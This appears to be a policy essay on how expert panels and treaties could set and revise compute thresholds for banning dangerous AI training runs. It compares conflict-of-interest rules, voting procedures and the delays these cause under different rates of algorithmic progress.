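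Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Officials who mostly meet companies will mostly hear companies' estimates, though the meetings don't prove influence.

Companies may also shape the tests. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that evaluations and benchmarks can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. This matters for any panel that uses test scores to decide whether to lower a threshold.

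Lobbying over AI thresholds has mostly happened while legislators were still writing the law. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed, and legislators adopted several of them in August. After complaints from open-source developers, they also added a threshold so that anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model would not have a developer's duties. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI still opposed it.

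Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022, later became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a French AI developer. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives criticised the draft AI Act. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for the models behind products like ChatGPT with codes of conduct. The final Act kept binding rules and the 10^25 FLOP threshold. None of this proves that O changed the French position. France and Germany didn't need much persuading, as they have since asked for a higher threshold to help their own companies.

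Advocates of stricter rules have used similar methods. Politico reported in December 2023 that staff at RAND, an American think tank, had helped to draft President Biden's order on AI, which set the 10^26 reporting threshold. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Officials were relying on people whose funder already had a view, which is the usual complaint about advisers from industry. Outside experts often help with drafting, though, and this isn't capture in itself.

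### Membership rules compared

Members of the EU's scientific panel face strict limits on ties to AI companies. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission appoints up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms after an open call. During their term, they may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publish their interests and any relevant interests of close family members.

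More than 1,000 people applied for the 60 seats, according to a university spokesman quoted in Metro.cz's *Dva univerzitní odborníci z Ostravy budou v panelu EU pro umělou inteligenci*. Applications closed in September 2025 and the Commission announced the members in June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission reports that most members are academics and that the panel's expertise includes measuring compute. Company staff can join as soon as they leave their jobs. One member, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI.

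These rules protect the panel from companies much better than from the Commission. The Commission chooses the members, appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and decides who works on each task. Its AI Office helps to run the secretariat, which handles conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The AI Office can refuse a request for a company's data even if a third of the members support it. The Commission pays experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so an expert who drafts an alert on the panel's own initiative is not paid for that work. The Commission also decides on reappointments in 2028, which could discourage members from criticising its delay in updating the 10^25 threshold.

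The Montreal Protocol takes nearly the opposite approach to industry. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, its assessment panel should have about 18 to 22 members. Governments nominate them, and the parties appoint them for up to four years at a time. While serving, members may not represent a government at the treaty's meetings or take instructions from anyone, but they may work for companies that make the controlled chemicals. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members* contains the 2026 declarations for one of the panel's committees. One co-chair is a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese producer of two classes of chemical that the treaty restricts, and AGC pays for his participation. Another co-chair volunteers for the Chinese producers' association.

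Government employees can serve too. One of the main panel's three co-chairs works for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which enforces the treaty's limits in the United States and funds her work on the panel, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Co-chairs*.

The panel's conflict-of-interest code relies on disclosure. Members declare their interests every year and report changes within 30 days. If they keep an interest secret, for example to protect commercial information, they must stay out of discussions on that topic. A conflict exists only if a reasonable person would think a current interest significantly impairs the member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage. A pending job application counts as a current interest, but the possibility of applying later doesn't. If a member disputes a conflict, the panel can exclude that member from the work only if three-quarters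 of the other members agree.

Gareau (2010) found that industry largely dominated civil society's representation in ozone politics, especially when the science was uncertain. The finding is about the wider negotiations, including those over methyl bromide, and doesn't show that industry members distorted the panel's advice. It is still a bad sign for AI, where the science is much less certain.

WHO's Director-General chooses the members of its drug committee from a standing list of experts. The members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from governments. The guidelines to WHO's tobacco treaty go further by advising governments not to put tobacco-industry employees on their delegations, according to a conference document from the WHO FCTC (2025). Governments can exclude cigarette companies because they can find out whether smoking is harmful without their help, but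 an AI panel would find it harder to do without AI developers.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no power over any threshold. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits it to civilian AI and asks it for one "non-prescriptive" report a year. Its 40 members serve three-year terms, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution doesn't bar company employees. It also encourages governments, foundations and private companies to fund the panel, provided that the contributions are made public.

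Appointments to the UN's artificial intelligence panel were disputed even though the panel has no power. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies. The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, an American representative complained that the selection had not been transparent and that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies.

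In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found gaps in the panel's first report, from July 2026. The panel named the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and included no declarations of members' interests. It warned that developers assess their own models, but relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about AI's abilities. The report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk also matched the research of some prominent members. Tucker and colleagues don't claim that anyone has captured the panel. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN body that proposed the panel.

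| Body | Who chooses the members | Company employees | Declarations of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | The Commission | Barred during their term | Public |
| Montreal assessment panel | Governments | Allowed | Public and renewed yearly |
| WHO drug committee | WHO's Director-General | WHO reviews each expert's interests | Made before meetings |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Not barred | Required, but missing from the first report |

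### A Director-General chosen by two governments

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues deliberately gives the United States and China control of the technical body. They appoint its Director-General, adopt its budget and fund it. AI companies have no formal role, but most of the leading ones are in those two countries and can lobby their own governments.

A Director-General who wanted a second term would hesitate to propose a cut that either government opposed. A single, longer term would remove that reason to hesitate.

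A powerful state can get an official it dislikes removed, as happened at the OPCW, the body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty. In 2002 the United States accused José Bustani, its first Director-General, of mismanagement and campaigned to remove him. Bustani thought the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty. Member states dismissed him in April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but he had already been replaced.

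Under the AI draft, one government probably couldn't dismiss the Director-General on its own, but it could keep the post empty, because a new appointment needs consensus and Article III doesn't provide for a deputy or an acting head. Ordinary proposals and emergency cuts both depend on the Director-General, so a government that opposed lower thresholds could block them by rejecting every candidate, without having to veto any proposal. The drafters could prevent this by letting the outgoing Director-General stay until a successor takes over.

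The budget has the same weakness, since one government could refuse to approve it. Continuing the previous year's budget by default would help. The Director-General can also disband technical divisions, so a government with enough influence could have a division closed for producing unwelcome results.

### Would the leading companies gain from a slower pace?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* notes that some observers suspect the leading companies of wanting rules that smaller rivals can't afford. The suspicion makes economic sense, because if safety testing cost every covered developer $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion but 20 percent at one that earns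 $100 million.

The column replies that the case for regulation rests on the view that such a powerful technology shouldn't be governed only by companies' own policies and competitive pressure, not on chief executives' motives. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also questions the suspicion, because technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. But it dates from April 2025, well before Amodei and Altman made their statements.

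The reply is right about whether to regulate, but it doesn't help much with where to set a threshold. Developers below a trigger threshold pay nothing to comply, so its level determines which rivals bear the cost. A leading company would gain most from a trigger low enough to cover its smaller rivals and a ban that started just above its own next model. Experts should therefore be as careful with a company's evidence when it asks for stricter rules as when it asks for looser ones.

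Amodei also promised to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access to Anthropic's systems. This access would help a technical body if the evaluators could report to it directly. If Anthropic could choose the evaluators or stop them from publishing, the body would still depend on Anthropic for its facts.

### The experts who know most

Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them. They know which methods saved compute and which tests went badly, which companies often keep secret. Without them, a panel may underestimate algorithmic progress and leave a prohibited threshold too high. But if they fill the panel, the people deciding whether to lower the threshold work for companies that lose money when it falls.

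Former employees are a partial solution, but their knowledge goes out of date. If a panel made them wait two years before joining, the compute needed for a given ability would fall ninefold during the wait, even at the slowest rate in the first section's table. This is a good reason to let people join soon after leaving a company, as the EU does, and to be stricter about any shares they still own in it. The EU rules require experts to declare any interest that might compromise their independence, but don't explicitly require them to sell shares.

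The Montreal panel could include industry experts partly because their employers had conflicting interests. If a CFC producer claimed that a use had no substitute, a company selling a substitute had good reason to disagree. AI developers also compete, but most would benefit from a higher limit on training. An AI panel that included industry experts would therefore be less likely to correct itself.

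A better arrangement is to let company engineers give evidence but not decide. The EU panel can already do this. If three members ask, the chair may request a hearing with outside groups, and the secretariat must publish who took part and what they concluded. As a fallback, the Convention on Biological Diversity allows experts with a possible conflict of interest to join a group, on certain conditions, if the group would otherwise lack the expertise it needs.

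### What would help

Independent testing would probably help most, because a body that can test models itself relies less on other people's figures. The EU is short of staff for this. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that its evaluation unit had 36 people. The AI Office has sought outside help and published the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* after a workshop on the subject. Outside evaluators need money and access that a developer can't withdraw, or they will have the same conflict of interest as the developer's own staff.

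Disclosure is easier, and the European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues argue that disclosure isn't enough by itself. They want the UN panel to have a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules for excluding members, pooled funding that no single donor can tie to a particular report, and more independence from the UN office that hosts it.

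Disclosure also does little about shared assumptions. The Montreal code doesn't treat a strong opinion as a conflict, which is sensible because experts have opinions about their field. Publishing reasons works better. The Montreal panel's reports must include minority views, and its committees must answer comments from the public. An AI panel could similarly publish each estimate of algorithmic progress it considered and the threshold each implies. If the majority used 3x a year and two members preferred 16x, governments would see the disagreement before they chose a threshold.

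Cooling-off periods can limit movement from the panel to industry. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the British testing institute, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. The UK's watchdog on former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for them until two years after he had left office. He could still advise the companies, and the condition had no legal force. It would be reasonable to bar members of a panel that sets a criminal threshold from working for a developer for a year after they leave, if the government paid them for that year. A much longer ban would put off the younger researchers the panel needs most.

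Courts can enforce rules on membership and require reasons, as they did with the Environmental Protection Agency, but judges are unlikely to notice a slight bias in an estimate. Legislators can question candidates before they take office. British parliamentary committees do this for some public posts, though ministers can ignore their advice. Such hearings also let politicians pressure the experts, so members should have fixed terms and lose their seats only for misconduct or an undeclared conflict of interest. Under such a rule, the Home Secretary couldn't have dismissed David Nutt for criticising the government's drug policy.

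## Speed, voting rules and safeguards compared

Even a well-chosen expert panel can't keep a threshold current if governments take two years to act on its advice. The table compares how each system turns a proposal into a binding rule. For the treaties, the last column shows the time until a change binds states, which may then need to pass national laws to bind companies.

| System | Who proposes | Who decides, and by what majority | If nobody acts on the proposal | Opt-out | Time to binding effect |
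|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Member states | A yearly conference, with no voting rule | Presumably no change | None stated | Not stated |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Technical secretariat | Majority of a 15-member council | No change | None | At once in an emergency |
| Scher and colleagues | Technical body | Technical body, unless the US or China vetoes | Probably takes effect; an emergency change lapses after 30 days | None | At once in an emergency |
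| EU AI Act | Commission | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Takes effect | None | 3 to 6 months after adoption |
| ControlAI's UK bill (accelerants) | Home Secretary | Home Secretary, with both Houses' approval | No change | None | No fixed period |
| UK drug law | Minister, after expert advice | Both Houses | No change | None | 18 days after the advice, for mephedrone |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, US | Energy Secretary | Both chambers of Congress and the president | No change | None | No deadline |
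| SB 53, California | State technology department | Legislature | No change | None | About a year |
| US temporary drug bans | Attorney General | Attorney General | Takes effect, then lapses after two or three years | None | 30 days after notice |
| Chemical Weapons Convention schedules | Any member state | All members by silence; after an objection, consensus or two-thirds | Takes effect if the Council recommended it | None | About 12 months unopposed; 20 for Novichoks |
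| Montreal adjustments | Any party | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities in both groups of countries | No change | None | At least 14 to 16 months |
| 1961 drug convention | Any party or WHO | More than half of those voting, on WHO's recommendation | No change | None | On notice of the decision |
| 1971 drug convention | Any party or WHO | Two-thirds of all 53 commission members | No change | Partial | 180 days after notice |
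| Rotterdam Convention | Expert committee | Consensus | No change | None, but states control their own imports | About 4 months after one recent decision |
| Stockholm Convention | Any party | Consensus, or three-quarters of those voting | No change | Yes | About a year after notice |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Member governments | Consensus | No change | Governments license their own exports | Up to 3 years to add a technology |

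A simple-majority rule doesn't guarantee speed. The 1961 drug convention has one, yet states voted on cannabis 22 months after they received WHO's advice. Yearly meetings and late proposals can delay a decision as much as a demanding voting rule.

### Delay measured in algorithmic progress

This table shows how much the compute needed for a given ability would fall during some of these delays, at three of the rates from the first section.

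| Delay | Example | At 3x a year | At 6x a year | At 16x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Life of an emergency change under the draft by Scher and colleagues | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 6 months | Longest EU objection period | 1.7x | 2.4x | 4x |
| 12 months | Unopposed chemical weapons listing | 3x | 6x | 16x |
| 15 months | Montreal adjustment | 3.9x | 9.4x | 32x |
| 27 months | From the Salisbury attack to the Novichok listing | 12x | 56x | 512x |

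After 27 months at 3x a year, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to prohibit the same models, or to 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP at 6x a year.

A threshold can get even further out of date, because it stays in force until the next one replaces it. If reviews begin every R years and the procedure takes D years, the evidence behind a threshold is R + D years old on its last day. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls by a factor of 3.3 over that time with yearly reviews and a 30-day procedure, and by 3.0 with six-monthly reviews and a six-month procedure, even though the second procedure takes six times as long. Drafters should therefore fix the dates of reviews as well as the deadlines for voting.

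A legislature can also allow for delay by setting the threshold low. Suppose it takes 10^24 FLOP to train a dangerous model today, that this figure falls threefold each year, and that the threshold may go two years without revision. A ban on training runs above 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP would cover dangerous models for the full two years, but for most of that time it would also stop researchers from doing harmless runs.

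A working ban on research into better algorithms would make all these delays less harmful. If it held progress to 1.5x a year, algorithms would improve by a factor of 2.5 over 27 months instead of 12. Scher and colleagues think such a ban is feasible partly because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, so states could keep track of many of them. But they estimate that millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and they accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware would be hard to detect. Whoever sets the threshold therefore couldn't be sure how well the ban was working.

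### A simple voting model

Suppose each state approves a new threshold with probability p, independently of the others. Consensus requires all n states to approve, so the chance of adopting the threshold is p^n. If p is 0.95, two states reach consensus about 90 percent of the time and 20 states about 36 percent. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states, and a group that size would reach consensus about once in 20,000 attempts.

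A two-thirds rule needs only 14 of the 20 states and fails about once in 30,000 attempts. With 193 states it practically never fails. With two states it is the same as consensus, because one vote is only half.

A compute threshold needs repeated revision, which is even harder under consensus. The chance that five revisions in a row succeed is 60 percent when two states must agree and 0.6 percent when 20 must agree.

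The two-thirds rule does well in this model only because each state is so likely to approve. If each state approves with probability 0.6, a proposal passes 25 percent of the time with 20 states and about 3 percent with 193. Adding voters makes the outcome more predictable, whether the proposal passes or fails.

Real governments don't decide independently, because they read the same evidence and often follow their allies. This makes consensus easier than the model suggests. If the 20 states formed four blocs that each voted as one, consensus would succeed 81 percent of the time. But blocs make the two-thirds rule less reliable. If eight of the 20 states always voted together, the rule would fail about 5 percent of the time, because their refusal would leave at most 12 votes in favour, two short of the number needed.

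Opposition also tends to persist. A state that produces asbestos has much the same reason to object at every conference, so the ten failures to list chrysotile were not independent of one another. If one state is certain to refuse, consensus fails however strongly the others are in favour.

The model also treats the proposal as fixed, whereas diplomats rewrite proposals to win votes. If exemptions raised each state's probability of approval from 0.95 to 0.99, consensus among 20 states would succeed 82 percent of the time, but the rule would be weaker. A proposed cut to 3 × 10^23 FLOP might become a cut to 6 × 10^23, and any state could hold out for more concessions because the others need its consent. Under a two-thirds rule, supporters can seek another state's vote instead.

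Holding out is sometimes legitimate. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* points out that a veto lets weak states block decisions that would harm them and ask powerful states for concessions. Without that protection, some weak states might not join.

### When a state loses the vote

The voting model does not cover what happens after the vote, when a state that loses may not obey. Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, describes a trade-off. If a treaty needs every state's consent, states that contribute to the problem can stay out, which he calls a participation deficit. Binding states to new rules they never accepted covers more states, but those states may be less willing to comply, and no world police force can make them.

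Helfer argues that a state can refuse to comply with a rule even if, as a defender of majority voting could say, it consented to future votes when it joined. He adds that it has more reason to refuse when the rule burdens it more than it expected. An outvoted state might try to renegotiate or leave, but he considers non-compliance its most plausible option.

International lawmaking can be very fast when it doesn't need each state's consent. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered all UN members to criminalise the financing of terrorism, taking the core rules from a treaty that only four states had ratified. In principle, the Council could impose a lower compute threshold worldwide just as quickly. But each of its five permanent members has a veto, so under the voting model such a proposal would pass at most 77 percent of the time.

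Whether states comply depends partly on what they gain by cheating. Helfer compares the fight against terrorism to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, so a state that trusts others to do their part has good reason to do its own. Pollution is a harder problem, because each state can benefit from other countries' cuts without making its own.

A compute ban could resemble either case, depending on what governments believe. A government that thinks superintelligence would kill everyone gains nothing by building it first, and might accept being outvoted on a lower threshold. One that expects to control superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage has a strong reason to cheat. Majority voting would therefore work best among governments that already agree about the danger. When Helfer wrote, environmental treaties had used such procedures only where members largely agreed on the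 need to act, so they were untested on fundamental disagreements.

States rarely give up all their safeguards at once. A treaty that allows amendments by majority vote usually still requires each state to ratify them, while one that treats a state's silence as acceptance usually requires consensus to adopt the change. Helfer cites Jutta Brunnée, a legal scholar who considers the ordinary treaty process too slow for environmental problems. Yet Brunnée found only a few environmental treaties that let members change important annexes with no opt-out.

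### Why fear of later changes weakens treaties

Governments can also protect themselves before they sign. In 2001 the political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal proposed that states want more flexibility in an agreement when the future is more uncertain, when they disagree more sharply over how to share the gains, or when more states take part. All three conditions would apply to a global compute ban, since nobody knows how fast algorithms will improve and a lower threshold would hurt some countries much more than others.

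Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares flexibility to an insurance policy, because states will accept more demanding duties if they can adjust or leave an agreement that turns out badly. If they can do so too easily, some will abandon their duties whenever these become inconvenient, and others will put less effort into complying. If leaving is too hard, states may never reach an agreement, or may break it when complying becomes more burdensome. Koremenos and a co-author found exit clauses in 60 percent of 142 sampled treaties, but in fewer than half of the security agreements.

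A government that fears later cuts to a threshold may therefore demand a veto, insist on weak duties or stay out of the treaty. Environmental negotiators often start with a framework convention, which contains modest commitments and a procedure for agreeing stricter ones later. An AI treaty could likewise start with reporting duties, but dangerous training would remain legal until governments agreed stricter rules. Governments might even prefer a declaration with no legal force. *Collective decision making in international governance* describes a wider retreat from binding treaties since the 1990s.

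Opt-outs and easy exits are a poor fit for a compute ban, since a single state outside it could defeat its purpose. Scher and colleagues would attach severe consequences to leaving, and suggest that the United States and China could even install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chip clusters. In return, both governments would have a veto over the technical body.

Other members would have no veto and no practical way to leave, the two protections that The Loop credits with winning the support of weaker states. Scher and colleagues propose offering these members security and access to AI infrastructure, and threatening sanctions if necessary. Those incentives might persuade countries to join the treaty, but they might stop being enough after a later cut to the threshold.

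### Treating silence as consent

Tacit acceptance saves the time states would otherwise spend ratifying a change, which can be years. It also requires a government that opposes the change to object publicly by a deadline, when it might have preferred to stall.

Opt-out rules weaken consent. When UN staff once suggested that some treaties should bind every state that neither voted against them nor opted out, governments objected strongly, according to a 1985 UN review that Helfer cites. A small foreign ministry could easily overlook a technical notice about FLOP thresholds, and the country's researchers might then face a limit that nobody in their government had considered.

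The number of objections needed to force a vote greatly affects how often votes happen. If each of 20 states independently objects with probability 0.05, at least one will object 64 percent of the time, and three or more will object 8 percent of the time. A treaty that required three objections would therefore avoid most votes while still letting a small group of worried states demand one. Developers would lose little certainty if the proposal and the deadline were public.

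### Emergency changes that lapse or stand

An emergency change takes effect before governments have approved it, so whether it lasts depends heavily on what they must do to end it. Suppose the United States and China each independently have a 95 percent chance of supporting an emergency cut. If the cut lapses unless both approve it, it stays in force about 90 percent of the time. If it stands until both vote to reverse it, it stays in force 99.75 percent of the time, because either government can keep it in place on its own.

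A threshold cut that stays in force gives developers a stable rule to plan around. But an official who can make lasting changes in an emergency may start to call ordinary problems emergencies.

A longer temporary period would be a reasonable compromise for cuts. Thirty days is very short for two governments that disagree, while six months would give them time to test the evidence and prepare national rules. If the cut then lapsed, the old threshold would be 1.7 times less restrictive than it was six months earlier, even at 3x a year. The governments should therefore have to choose a new threshold before the six months end instead of returning automatically to the old one.

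### Experts tighten, states relax

Under a one-way rule, experts may lower the threshold on their own but need states' approval to raise it. A lower threshold can then take effect within days, and a company that wants a looser limit must persuade governments as well as the experts. But states give up their say over the changes that restrict their companies most.

Mistakes can accumulate in one direction because the experts can correct a threshold that is too high at their next review but need the states to correct one that is too low. If each estimate is equally likely to err either way, four reviews have a 94 percent chance of producing at least one that is too low.

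This would be a serious flaw in a list of drugs, because a harmless drug that experts banned by mistake would stay harmless. With a compute threshold, algorithmic progress gradually corrects the mistake of setting it too low. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, a threshold set at half the right level becomes right after about seven and a half months, provided the experts don't change it.

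The correction would be much slower if a research ban worked, taking more than seven years at 1.1x a year. A one-way rule therefore suits a period of rapid progress better than a successful long-term halt. Drafters could require states to confirm each cut after two years, so that an early mistake didn't restrict research for a decade.

### A threshold that falls by formula

There is no delay if a formula cuts the threshold every year unless states vote to stop it. This is also the only design here that would let developers know the planned limit years ahead.

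States would have to agree to all these cuts when they joined, before they knew what they would have to give up, so they would care a great deal about the rule for stopping a cut. If the United States and China both had to agree to stop one, either could keep the threshold falling by refusing. If either could stop a cut alone, each would have the same veto as before but would have to use it openly.

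The formula could also be wrong. If it assumed 3x a year and the true rate was 2x, the threshold would be 3.4 times too strict after three years. Experts would still have to revise the assumed rate, but a slow revision would do less damage. If the true rate is 6x and a correction takes 27 months, a fixed threshold would fall behind by a factor of 56, while one that was already falling 3x a year would fall behind by a factor of about five.

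A formula that lowers the threshold also needs a minimum, because without one the ban would eventually cover runs too small to monitor. States should have to decide before that point whether they can enforce a lower threshold.

### Fixed criteria

A treaty can let experts revise the thresholds but give them a fixed test and a minimum threshold, like those suggested earlier for a US criminal limit. It could also limit each yearly change to a factor of three. Governments would then know before joining how far the experts could go, so they would have less need for a veto.

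Such limits keep thresholds from falling fast enough when progress is faster than the drafters expected. If progress were 6x a year, a threshold that may fall only threefold a year would be twice as high as it should be after one year and eight times as high after three. An emergency power could let the body exceed the yearly limit, but it would also remove some of the reassurance that the limit gives states.

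Criteria expressed in words are easier to dispute than a number. Scher and colleagues note that treaties often use numerical caps to avoid arguments over interpretation, and cite a 1974 agreement that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. To combine the two, experts could test existing models against the criteria and publish a FLOP limit for future runs. Developers would then have a number to follow, and governments could still challenge the judgement behind it.

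Each lowered threshold should stay in force while a challenge to it is reviewed, as decisions under the UN drug conventions normally do. Otherwise a government could delay any new threshold by appealing against it.
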